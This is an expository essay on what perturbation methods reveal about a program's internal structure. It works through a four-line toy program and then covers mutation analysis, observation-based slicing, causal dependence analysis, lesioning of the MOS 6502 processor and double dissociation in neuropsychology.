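# Inferring a program's internal structure from its sensitivity to perturbation, and the limits of that inference

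## What can be learned by breaking one part of a program at a time?

Perturbation analysis investigates how a computation works by interfering with it. An investigator changes one part of a program, leaves the rest alone, and compares the output with the intact program's. If the output changes, that part affects it. Software engineers do this to lines of code, hardware researchers to transistors, and machine-learning researchers to the units of neural networks. They all hope to infer how the system works inside from these responses.

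Breaking one part of a program at a time is most useful when reading the program does not explain its behavior. A person can print out every number in a neural network and still not know why it answers as it does. Even a system that people designed piece by piece can become hard to follow once the pieces interact.

### One function, many programs

A *function* maps each input to an output. A *program* is a particular way of computing a function, and many programs can compute the same one. Two sorting programs can return the same result for every list, even though one swaps neighbouring items until none are out of order and the other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. These programs have different internal structures, but someone who saw only their inputs and outputs, and not how long they took, could not tell which was running.

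The investigator first has to decide what counts as a part. A *component* is anything the investigator can disturb separately, such as a line of code, a transistor, an entry in the code of a Turing machine, or an attention head in a language model. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and an attention head is a unit that moves information from word to word. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a component while the rest of the program keeps running. *Sensitivity* is how much perturbing a component changes the output over a stated set of inputs.

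### A program with four lines

The following program takes three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and returns one.

```
(1) a = x1 AND x2
(2) b = x1 AND x2
(3) c = x3
(4) out = (a OR b) XOR c
```

AND gives 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so line 4 in effect takes (a OR b) and flips it whenever c is 1. Lines 1 and 2 do the same job, as programs sometimes contain duplicates, by design or by accident.

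We assume that the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The perturbation is a *knockout to 0*, which means that after a line computes its value, we overwrite the value with 0 and then run line 4 as usual. On the input 1 1 1, the intact program has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1, so the output is 1 XOR 1 = 0. If we knock out a, b still makes (a OR b) equal to 1, so the output stays at 0. If we knock out c instead, the output becomes 1 XOR 0 = 1.

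| x1 x2 x3 | Intact output | With a = 0 | With b = 0 | With c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Outputs changed** | | **0 of 8** | **0 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

The score for c is 4 rather than 8 because c was already 0 on half of the inputs, so the knockout changed nothing there. If the investigator had tried only the four inputs with x3 = 0, the same knockout would have scored 0 of 4. A sensitivity therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

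Another program that computes the same function would have different scores. If we delete line 2 and change line 4 to a XOR c, every output stays the same, but knocking out a now changes 2 of the 8 outputs (those for 1 1 0 and 1 1 1). If we instead store the eight answers in a lookup table, setting one stored answer to 0 changes one output if the answer was 1, and none if it was already 0. The basic case for the method is that these three programs have identical outputs but respond differently to damage.

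### Four grades of structural claim

"Internal structure" covers several claims, and some are much stronger than others. For the four-line program the true ones are these:

1. *Which parts matter.* Line 3 does, and so does at least one of lines 1 and 2.
2. *Which parts depend on which.* Lines 1 and 2 each depend on x1 and x2, line 3 depends on x3, and line 4 depends on the other three lines, which do not depend on one another.
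3. *What each part computes.* Lines 1 and 2 compute the AND of the first two bits. Line 3 copies the third.
4. *What algorithm the parts form.* Take the AND of the first two bits and flip the result if the third bit is 1.

Someone who knows the algorithm and how the lines carry it out can work out everything further up the list without an experiment. Moving down the list takes evidence at every step. Much of the experimental work aims only at the first grade on the list. *Ablation* usually means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or its value on some other input, so that its normal contribution is lost. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, describes ablation as measuring the causal importance of components, not the causal relationships between them.

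A reader who has never seen the four lines and gets only the bottom row of the table (0, 0 and 4) would naturally conclude that lines 1 and 2 are dead code, computed but never used. If the reader also learned that no other line reads x1 or x2, those bits would seem not to matter either, and the program would seem to pass x3 straight through to the output.

All of that is wrong, but "the output is x3" gives the right answer on six of the eight inputs and fails only on 1 1 0 and 1 1 1, so a spot check might well confirm it. The mistake is to assume that because losing either a or b alone changes nothing, losing both also changes nothing. Each line can make up for the loss of the other, which is called redundancy. A programmer who trusted the bottom row and deleted both lines would be left with a program that really does just copy x3.

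The full table is better evidence than its totals. With c at 0, the output is 1 on exactly the two inputs where x1 and x2 are both 1, so something other than line 3 must be computing their AND. But the table still leaves open where that happens. Take a second program with the same first three lines and this fourth one:

```
(4) out = (x1 AND x2) XOR c
```

Here lines 1 and 2 really are dead code, so a programmer can delete both without harm. Yet every cell of the table is the same as before. Single knockouts to 0 therefore cannot distinguish the program in which a and b back each other up from the program in which they are useless.

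Claims about line 3 have a similar problem at the third grade. Knocking out c changes the output exactly when x3 is 1. This is consistent with c carrying the value of x3, as it does in the original program, but does not prove it. Suppose line 3 set c to the constant 1 and line 4 read (a OR b) XOR (c AND x3). The table would again be identical, but c would carry no information about the input and would only control whether x3 can affect the output.

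The table supports narrower claims. On inputs where x3 is 1, the program needs line 3 to give the right output. It can do without either one of lines 1 and 2 as long as the other is in place. These are claims of the first grade, and they hold only under the conditions stated.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if disturbing the component makes the behaviour fail, and *sufficient* if supplying the component's value is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) frames the question as "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?" and treats a neuron as causally important if removing it does significant harm. That inference is reasonably sound, but a harmless removal does not prove that a component is unimportant.

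Line 1 shows why. The program outputs 0 on 0 0 0. If we replace the value of a in that run with 1, its value in a run on 1 1 0, line 4 computes (1 OR 0) XOR 0 = 1, which is the output for 1 1 0. So a is sufficient for this behaviour but not necessary, because knocking a out on 1 1 0 leaves the output unchanged. Line 1 can therefore determine the output in this experiment, even though it scored 0 of 8 in the earlier one.

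The input bit x1 is the opposite case, if one treats it as a component too. On 1 1 0, setting x1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so x1 is necessary on that input. But setting x1 to 1 in the run on 0 0 0 leaves the output at 0, because x2 is still 0 and the AND fails. Line 3 passes both tests. Knocking out c on 0 0 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, and writing c = 1 into the run on 0 0 0 changes it from 0 to 1.

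### Where the practice comes from

Long before computer programs existed, physiologists removed parts of brains to find out what each part did. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) borrow this technique, called ablation, from neuroscience to study how neural networks hold information. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI systems, credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with naming ablation testing in 1975 by analogy with similar studies in biology.

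Newell was writing about speech-understanding systems, which engineers built from modules that each supplied one sort of knowledge, such as the sounds of a language or its grammar. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that even in a deliberately engineered system, nobody may know quite what a given module contributes, and that a practical way to learn is to remove it and measure the whole system again. This works only if the system still functions to some degree without the module, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* also notes. Without line 4, for example, the toy program produces no output to compare.

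The term "ablation" has since spread to experiments with a different purpose. Hütten and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers now use "ablation study" for almost any comparison of variants, including changes to training settings, and often run one to justify a design after the fact. They typically make the change before training and keep the new module if the version with it scores higher. This is a reasonable way to choose a design, but it is weak evidence about how the finished network works, because the variant without the module is a different network, trained without it from the start.

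The gap between the two purposes shows up in DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and draws a box around each. It has an encoder, which builds features of the image, and a decoder, which turns them into predictions. Hütten and colleagues report that when DETR's designers removed every encoder block before training, detection accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points. Taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2 points. From these results, Hütten's group expected the decoder's attention layers to be the most sensitive part of the network.

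They then set random portions of a trained DETR's weights to zero without retraining it, using 100 random selections at each level of damage. The encoder's attention layers turned out to be the most sensitive after all. Zeroing half of the targeted weights there cut the score for how well predicted boxes match true ones by 39 percentage points, from a baseline of about 70. The same damage to the decoder layers that read from the encoder cut it by 26 points, and damage to the decoder's other attention layers barely affected the boxes.

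The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of experiments used different scores and removed different amounts. Still, the likely explanation is that a network trained without an encoder learns another way to do much of the job, while a network trained with one comes to rely on it. The designers' experiment helps show whether an encoder is worth having. Only the later experiment is about internal structure, because it helps show whether this particular network uses the encoder it has.

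All such experiments rest on the premise, seldom stated, that what goes on inside a program is "revealed by the pattern of responses of a system to perturbations", as Murfet and Troiani (2026) put it in *Programs as Singularities*. Their paper develops a mathematical theory of Turing machines whose codes may occasionally be misread. They admit that no general formal definition of a program's internal structure exists to check the premise against, so their evidence consists of worked examples in which they know a machine's structure and look for its trace in the responses.

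The word "pattern" in that sentence covers far more than three totals at the bottom of a table. It includes the responses to each input, the correlations between the effects of different parts and, in Murfet and Troiani's own theory, the effects of several errors in a single run. The toy program's misleading totals of 0, 0 and 4 therefore don't refute the premise. They do show that it needs testing, one grade at a time, by asking which perturbations would be enough to distinguish a program from its rivals.

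## How do software engineers recover a program's dependences by changing its code?

One part of a program *depends* on another if changing the second can affect the first. The simplest way to find these dependences is to read the code, which compilers and other tools do automatically. Engineers call this *static analysis*. Line 4 of the toy program contains a, b and c, so a static tool lists all three as dependences of the output.

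That list is correct, and better than the knockout totals of 0, 0 and 4, which made a and b look like dead code. But a static tool has to allow for every possible run of the program, so it tends to list too much on larger programs. It also treats all dependences alike. *Causal program dependence analysis* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2025) compares the statement b = a + 42 with b = (a == 42), which only records whether a equals 42. Any change to a alters b in the first statement but few do in the second, yet a static tool reports the same dependence for both.

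Engineers have developed methods that change the program, run it and compare the results, including mutation analysis, observation-based slicing and causal program dependence analysis.

### Small edits and the tests that catch them

In *mutation analysis*, a tool copies the program and makes one small edit to the copy, such as replacing "equal to" with "not equal to". The tool then runs the program's tests on the edited copy, called a *mutant*. In *Learning from Mutants* (2026), a test *kills* a mutant if it distinguishes the mutant from the original program, and a mutant that no test kills *survives*.

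Engineers mostly use mutants to grade their tests, since tests that miss many artificial faults will probably miss real ones too. But a killed mutant also shows that the edited spot can affect the program's output. Here are three mutants of the toy program, run on all eight inputs.

| Edit | Outputs changed | Inputs that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1: AND becomes OR | 4 of 8 | those where exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1 |
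| Line 4: XOR becomes OR | 1 of 8 | 1 1 1 |
| Line 4: OR becomes AND | 0 of 8 | none |

The first edit reveals a dependence that the knockouts missed. It sometimes makes a equal to 1 when it should be 0, and b cannot cancel that error. The output changes, so it must depend on line 1. In the other program, whose fourth line computes x1 AND x2 directly, the same edit to line 1 does not change the output. This mutant therefore distinguishes two programs that had identical knockout tables.

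A mutant's survival, like a knockout score, depends on which inputs are used. An engineer who tested every input except 1 1 1 would see the second mutant survive.

A tool can also combine several edits in one *higher-order* mutant. For example, knocking out a and b together changes two of the eight outputs. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since a program with 1,000 possible edits has 499,500 pairs of edits and far more triples.

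### Edits that no test can catch

The third edit in the table survives for a different reason. Since a and b are always equal, a AND b is the same as a OR b, so no test can kill this mutant. Engineers call it an *equivalent mutant*. We can prove equivalence for the toy program by checking all eight inputs, but most programs have too many inputs to check this way.

Detecting equivalent mutants is also *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. Consider a program that runs another program Q and then prints 1, and a mutant that prints 0 instead. The two are equivalent only if Q runs forever, because then neither reaches its print statement. A perfect detector of equivalent mutants could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

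Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. They also tested language models as detectors on 3,302 pairs of programs and mutants in Java and 1,088 in C. The models beat ten older methods on a score that combines the share of their detections that were correct with the share of equivalent mutants they found. This makes them useful for filtering, but their predictions don't prove whether a mutant is equivalent.

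Such predictions can be badly wrong. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), a language model wrote tests and flagged some mutants as equivalent. The researchers checked by hand a sample of the flagged mutants that had survived all the model's tests. Only 24 were equivalent, and simple tests could kill 98 others.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a workflow in which Meta's engineers review only tests that kill a mutant. They therefore do not have to judge whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program, because a killed mutant cannot be. For researchers who use mutants to study a program's structure, one killed mutant is likewise enough to show that the edited spot matters, but a survivor may mean that the spot is irrelevant, that the edit was harmless or that the tests were too weak.

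### Errors that disappear before the output

An edit can also corrupt a program's internal state without changing its output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) builds on a framework with three steps. The run has to reach the faulty code, the faulty code has to make some stored value wrong, and the wrong value has to affect the output. An error is *masked* if the first two steps happen and the third does not.

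The toy program's score of 0 of 8 for `a` hides this distinction. On six inputs `a` was already 0, so the knockout changed nothing. On the other two, 1 1 0 and 1 1 1, the knockout made `a` wrong, but `b` masked the error in line 4.

Masking can occur without a duplicate. In an example from Jahangirova's group, a program should add 2 to x but instead multiplies it by 3, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If x starts at 5, the faulty program computes 15 and the correct one computes 7, but both leave remainder 3. If x starts at 4, they compute 12 and 6, and the error is visible because the remainders are 0 and 2.

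The remainder step masks errors because it discards information. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes *squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons's measure of this loss. Squeeziness is H(I) − H(O), the entropy of a step's input minus the entropy of its output, where entropy is the average number of bits of information a value carries. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, it carries 4 bits. Its remainder after division by 4 carries 2 bits, so the squeeziness is 2 bits. If an error replaces x with one of the other 15 values at random, the remainder has a 3 in 15 chance of staying the same and hiding the error.

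To measure how often masking happens in practice, Jahangirova and colleagues took 386 real bugs from six Java projects and compared the faulty and corrected versions step by step. When they tested one method (a named block of code) at a time, they found no masked errors in 258,372 runs. The fault either showed outside the method or never made a stored value wrong. With artificial mutants, they found masked errors in 33,362 of 889,375 runs, just under 4%.

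Masking was more common in a whole program, a JavaScript compiler, where it occurred in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%). That figure is shaky, because the inputs triggered only 22 of the compiler's 132 bugs, and a single bug accounts for 41 of the 60 cases. Rates measured on real bugs may also be underestimates in general, since people are less likely to notice and report a bug whose effects are usually masked. Still, an error has more chances to disappear in a long computation, which is a reason to check intermediate values as well as the final output.

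### Deleting lines for as long as nothing changes

Mutation analysis normally goes back to the original program after each edit. *Observation-based slicing* keeps the edits that do no harm and builds on them. A *slice* is a cut-down program that still computes some chosen variable correctly. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, introduced a tool that finds one as follows:

1. Choose a variable, a place in the code and a set of test inputs. Run the program and record every value the variable takes there.
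2. Starting from the last line, delete one line and try to build the program. If it will not build, try deleting two lines together, then three.
3. If the program builds, run it on the same inputs. Keep the deletion if the recorded values are all the same as before, and otherwise put the code back.
4. Move on to the next line, and repeat the whole pass until a pass deletes nothing.

The tool works without language-specific analysis, because it only deletes text and then builds and runs the result with the programmer's own tools. It can therefore slice a system written in several languages, which an ordinary static tool cannot.

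We can run the procedure by hand on the toy program, using all eight inputs and choosing `out` as the variable. Any unassigned variable reads as 0. Lines 4 and 3 stay, because deleting either one changes four of the eight outputs. Line 2 can be deleted, because `a` still supplies the AND. With line 2 gone, deleting line 1 would change two outputs, so line 1 stays. The slice is lines 1, 3 and 4.

If we start from the top instead, we delete line 1 and have to keep line 2, so the slice is lines 2, 3 and 4. Both slices compute the right function, and which duplicate remains depends only on the order in which we try the deletions. So a deleted line may have contributed to the result in the original program. Deleting it shows only that the remaining lines can compute the right function without it.

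Even so, building on earlier deletions works better than testing each line separately. The procedure deletes both lines 1 and 2 in the rival program, where they are dead code, but always keeps one of them in the toy program.

Binkley and colleagues also found that individually harmless deletions can break a program when combined. They compared their tool with *critical slicing*, an older method that tests each deletion separately on the original program and then makes all the harmless ones together. Their example sets a = 1 and b = 1 and then divides 5 by a + b. Deleting either assignment leaves the final result unchanged, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. Across 37 slicing tasks on ten programs, 26 of the critical slices either would not build or gave wrong values.

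The new tool also worked on bash, a widely used command-line program with 118,167 lines of source code in eight languages. The team chose a variable involved in arithmetic and let the tool delete lines from two of the source files. The tool removed 9,417 of their 10,804 lines while preserving all 80,425 recorded values of the variable. This took 42,793 attempts to build the program and almost six hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

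The guarantee covers only the inputs tested. If we leave out the two toy inputs where x1 and x2 are both 1, the procedure deletes lines 1 and 2, and the slice just copies x3. *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2015) notes that a method based on observed runs can only under-approximate the true slice. Static analysis usually over-approximates it.

Slices also depend on the conditions under which they are computed. Processing the files in reverse order gave slightly different slices of bash, and turning on compiler optimisation changed the results significantly. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, also warn that the method can produce unintuitive slices. A slice may therefore keep some lines because of how a particular machine builds and runs the program, even if they play no part in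 the computation the engineer is studying.

### Estimating how strongly one part affects another

A slice says only whether a line stays or goes. The method that Lee and colleagues propose, *causal program dependence analysis*, also estimates which parts affect which directly, and how often. It works in five steps:

1. Mark the components to study. These are the variables that the program assigns, the inputs to its functions, the conditions it tests and the values its functions return.
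2. Run the tests on the intact program and record the sequence of values at every component.
3. Run them again and again, overwriting one component each time. The tool flips true/false values and draws replacement numbers from a bell curve fitted to the values recorded earlier.
4. For each run, note which components' values changed. The result is a row of 0s and 1s.
5. Use these rows to work out each component's *parents*, the components that affect it directly, and then estimate the strength of each effect.

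Finding the parents is the hard part, because a change can pass through several components before it reaches the target. Lee's group tested two main procedures. The more successful one starts with every component that changed the target at least once when overwritten. It then looks for the smallest set of these components such that, whenever the target changed without being overwritten itself, at least one member of the set had changed too. A set that meets this condition is called a *hitting set*.

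On the toy program, flipping a changes the output on six of the eight inputs, and so does flipping b. Flipping c changes it on all eight. Each of the three can change the output while the other two stay fixed, so the hitting set must include all three. The method recovers the correct links and, unlike the slice, keeps both duplicates.

To measure strength, Lee and colleagues use two quantities from the theory of causal inference. The *average causal effect* of X on Y is

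P(Y changes | do(X changes)) − P(Y changes | do(X does not change)),

where P is a probability and "do" means that the investigator forces the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. This covers every route from X to Y. The *natural direct effect* counts only the direct route, with Y's other parents held fixed.

The team tested the method on four small programs, which classify triangles, count words, calculate parking fees, and check whether two aircraft are about to collide (tcas). They worked out the true dependences by hand and compared the hitting-set procedure with an alternative based on conditional probabilities. The alternative drops a possible parent only if the target is exactly as likely to change with it as without it, given the other candidates.

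| Program | Lines | True dependences | Hitting set: found / false | Conditional probability: found / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 20 | 19 | 19 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| Word count | 54 | 29 | 27 / 0 | 28 / 7 |
| tcas | 182 | 102 | 79 / 7 | 92 / 55 |
| Parking fees | 227 | 112 | 106 / 2 | 108 / 93 |

Overall, the hitting-set procedure found 231 of the 262 true dependences and reported 9 false ones. The alternative found 247 but reported 155 false ones, partly because estimates from a limited sample are rarely exactly equal. The hitting-set procedure did worst on tcas, where it missed 23 dependences. In a typical failure, a condition p controls two lines, one setting x and the next using x to compute y. Overwriting p always changes both x and y, so x alone seems to explain the changes in y, and the procedure drops y's dependence on p.

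Forcing changes can also correct a static tool's result. Lee's group gave an example in which a loop runs until a variable j meets some condition, and another variable, k, controls whether j advances on each pass. Changing k can delay j, but as long as the loop ends, j goes through the same steps and stops at the same value. A static tool still reports that the final j depends on k, because it follows the chain from k to the decision to advance and from that decision to j. The new method found every link in this chain but measured no effect of k on the final j. A chain of real dependences can therefore link two parts of a program without one affecting the other.

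For comparison, the team also looked at two earlier methods that estimate strength from how often data flows between parts in ordinary runs. Suppose a program computes c = 2 × a + (the remainder of b after division by 2), and runs this line half the time. The earlier methods give both a and b a strength of 0.5. But a change to b affects c only if it switches b between odd and even. If half of the changes do that, b affects c in only a quarter of runs.

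The difference helped in a debugging trial on a version of tcas that had "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to". An existing technique had narrowed the search to 37 components. Of these, 15 had an average causal effect above 0.5 on the output of the failing test, and the faulty one had the smallest effect of the 15 on the passing tests. The two earlier methods could not single it out. The trial illustrates a possible use, but one bug in one small program is little evidence of how well the method would work in general.

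The strengths also depend on the tests, even when the program stays the same. For the triangle program, the direct effect of the first side's length on the check for a valid triangle was 0.51 over all 125 tests, but 0.97 over the 65 tests whose sides form a triangle.

### Dependence is not yet computation

Of the three methods, causal program dependence analysis comes closest to showing which parts of a program depend on which, the second grade of structural claim. It does not try to show what each part computes, which is the third grade. Its rows of 0s and 1s record whether a value changed, but not what it changed to. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program for Newton's law of gravity. Changing a mass or the distance always changes the force, so the formula cannot be worked out from how often the force changes.

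The toy program has the same problem. Suppose we replace its last two lines with these:

```
(3) c = NOT x3
(4) out = NOT ((a OR b) XOR c)
```

NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the two changes cancel and every output stays the same. Line 3 now computes the opposite of its earlier value, but flipping any variable still changes the same other variables on the same inputs, and the slicing procedure keeps the same lines. An engineer could recover every dependence in both programs and still not know whether c holds x3 or its opposite.

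## What did damaging a microprocessor reveal about how it computes?

A neuroscientist who damages part of a brain cannot check the conclusions against a known explanation of how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console.

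The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains an adder made of logic gates such as AND, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording use this description, which most computer science students learn, as their standard for understanding the chip, so an experiment succeeds if it leads someone towards it.

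### Breaking transistors one at a time

An earlier team had stripped the casing from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the connections. Their map contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. It also includes 1,018 simpler ones that the team could not see and had to infer from the rest of the circuit. The map is accurate enough to run the original games in simulation.

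Jonas and Kording simulated three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged, or *lesioned*, one switching transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that the switch stayed on. They started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first picture. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

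| Games that the lesion stopped | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one count is probably off by one. About 385 transistors (11%) mattered to some of the games but not to others.

Jonas and Kording describe the lesions as removing transistors, but each lesion left a transistor stuck on, letting current through that a missing transistor would block. Some of the 1,565 harmless lesions may therefore have hit transistors that were already on whenever a game relied on them. Others may have hit transistors that the chip doesn't use while starting these games. A lesion that garbled the first picture without preventing it would also have counted as harmless.

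### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Damaging any one of 186 transistors stopped only a single game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the games share. The difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders lies entirely in the games' code, which the processor reads from a separate memory.

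Damage to an adder could stop only one game because a fault can affect some sums and not others. An adder works through two binary numbers column by column, much as people add on paper, and carries a 1 to the next column when needed. If a fault loses the carry out of the fourth column, the chip still computes 3 + 4 as 7, because no carry leaves that column, but it computes 9 + 8 as 1 instead of 17. A game that never needs this carry before its first picture will start normally, while another game may crash.

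We can get the same effect in the four-line program. Let game A consist of the inputs 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 0 1, and game B of the single input 1 1 0. The correct output is 1 for all four inputs. We hold one variable at a fixed value and see in which game the program still gives the right output.

| Damage | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| a stuck at 1 | fails | works |
| c stuck at 1 | works | fails |
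| c stuck at 0 | fails | works |

Both games run all four lines, but if we only hold variables at 1, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, line 1 looks like a part for game A and line 3 like a part for game B. In game A, a and b are both 0, so the output is 1 only because line 3 sets c to 1. Holding c at 1 doesn't reveal this dependence because c is already 1. If we hold c at 0 instead, line 3 looks like a part for game A.

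The kind of damage matters less in some systems. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a simulated reading network that Plaut and Shallice damaged by cutting connections, deleting units or adding noise to the connection strengths. All three produced equivalent deficits. Plaut and Shallice explained that the network settles into stable states, and that any of the three kinds of damage can distort these states so that the network responds to a word by settling into the state for a related word. A switch has only two states, on and off, so it has no neighbouring states of this kind.

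Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" confuses being needed for a task with being specific to it. If Donkey Kong fails to start when a transistor is stuck on, the game depends on that transistor working normally, at least on this simulated chip, and testing more games cannot change that. But the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong only if no other game depends on it, and testing another game could show that one does. Jonas and Kording tested only two other games, and they doubt that their results would hold for more.

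Even a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs might do something ordinary, such as help decode an instruction that no other game uses. Lesion experiments on every game would then make the transistor seem specific to Donkey Kong, even though its job is decoding.

### Two arguments about broken radios

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview, the British psychologist Richard Gregory recalled making a similar objection decades earlier in his first paper, at a cybernetics meeting at the National Physical Laboratory. Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling. Gregory's explanation is that the radio without the part is a different system, in which each remaining part works under new conditions. The howl may therefore reveal little about what the missing part did in the intact radio.

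The toy program also "howls" when c is stuck at 1, because it then outputs 1 on the input 0 0 0. An investigator might conclude that line 3 exists to suppress a 1 on that input, but it only copies x3.

On the real chip, several registers share wires with other parts, and certain transistors control when each register connects to those wires. If one of those transistors is stuck on, its register may interfere with whatever else uses the wires. A game could then crash during an operation that doesn't involve that register.

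Gregory thought localisation was broadly correct, in that vision depends on one region of the brain and memory on another. But he objected to working out what each region does by removing it, and he thought that recording which regions become active raises the same problem.

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik was puzzled that biologists seemed to understand some processes less as they published more about them. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which has about a hundred components.

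His biologists take many identical working radios and remove one component at a time. One of them finds a wire whose loss stops the music and traces it to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student finds a graphite object that also seems essential and shows that the radio can play without the rod. Some radios need the rod and others, apparently identical, need the graphite object. Somebody then discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The rod and the graphite object are probably aerials for different wavebands. Each is necessary in one switch position and useless in the other, so whether the rod is necessary depends on how the switch is set.

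Lazebnik accepts that a complete catalogue of the radio's parts, their connections and the effects of removing them would sometimes be enough to repair it. If a component has burnt out, a biologist can see the damage and replace it. But a radio also has adjustable components, and it may be silent because several of them are slightly out of tune. A biologist couldn't tell this from their appearance or connections. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the relevant quantities, such as how much charge a component stores at a given voltage, but the biologists' catalogue records only whether removing a part stopped the music.

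Lazebnik concludes that biology needs a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use, but he admits that he may be exaggerating how little purely experimental methods can do. His argument is therefore weaker than Gregory's in that it leaves open whether removing parts would be informative if experimenters measured more and had a quantitative model to compare the results with.

### Double dissociation

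Neuropsychologists reason from lesions more carefully by comparing patients with opposite deficits. Suppose a patient with damage to one brain area speaks badly but understands speech well. That area may be important for speaking in particular, or speaking may be harder than understanding, so that even a mild injury affects it. If a patient with damage to another area has the opposite problem, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, because speaking cannot be both harder and easier than understanding.

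This pattern, in which damage to A impairs only task 1 and damage to B impairs only task 2, is called a *double dissociation*. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, researchers take it as evidence that the two areas function relatively independently. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. On one traditional view, the inference is valid only if the mind consists of separate modules, an assumption that has drawn extensive criticism.

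The toy program produces a double dissociation even though it has no module for either game. Only game A fails when `a` is stuck at 1, and only game B fails when `c` is stuck at 1. The chip can also produce a double dissociation if disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, even though both games run on the same adder and registers. We can infer that the two transistors are not interchangeable, but not that each is used only for one game.

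The toy games are artificial, since we chose the inputs to produce the pattern. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested the inference on a simulation of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. They damaged parts of this network and calculated how much activity the other parts lost. When they applied each conventional kind of lesion inference to the results, every kind, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

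Such errors can happen when damage to one area cuts off the input to a healthy area, which then falls quiet. A researcher may then credit the damaged area with work that the quiet one normally does. Young and colleagues used a simulation, so their result shows that the inference can fail, but not how often it has misled people who study real patients. They went on to look for a more reliable way to infer function from lesions.

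*From Action to Cognition* offers a good reply to part of this criticism. It argues that lesion studies have mainly helped separate mental functions into components, not locate them in the brain. Many researchers paid little attention to the exact location of the damage. On this view, a double dissociation between speaking and understanding shows that the two abilities rely on partly different processes, wherever in the brain those processes occur.

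That reply avoids the problem of location, but the toy program still counts against it. Damage can disrupt game A or B without affecting the other, even though the same algorithm handles both, because the variables hold different values during each game. The reply is more convincing for broad abilities such as speaking, which researchers can test with many words and sentences, than for a "game" made of one input.

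Lesion studies are still widely used. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* describes matching lesions to symptoms as a foundational approach, but it models symptoms as arising from networks of regions instead of assigning each symptom to one region. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* uses game theory to estimate how much each of several regions contributes to a behaviour.

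### Could a better lesion experiment have found the adder?

A critic might object that Jonas and Kording damaged the wrong parts, because their own description of the processor is mostly about registers, decoders and arithmetic and hardly mentions individual transistors. They accept that disabling something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might show roughly which parts carry out which functions. They think this would be only an early step towards understanding, because knowing where a function is carried out does not explain how.

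The choice of tasks matters more. Starting a game uses many operations, so a failure gives little indication of which one broke. Jonas and Kording say the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They used games partly because neuroscientists cannot load custom code into an animal.

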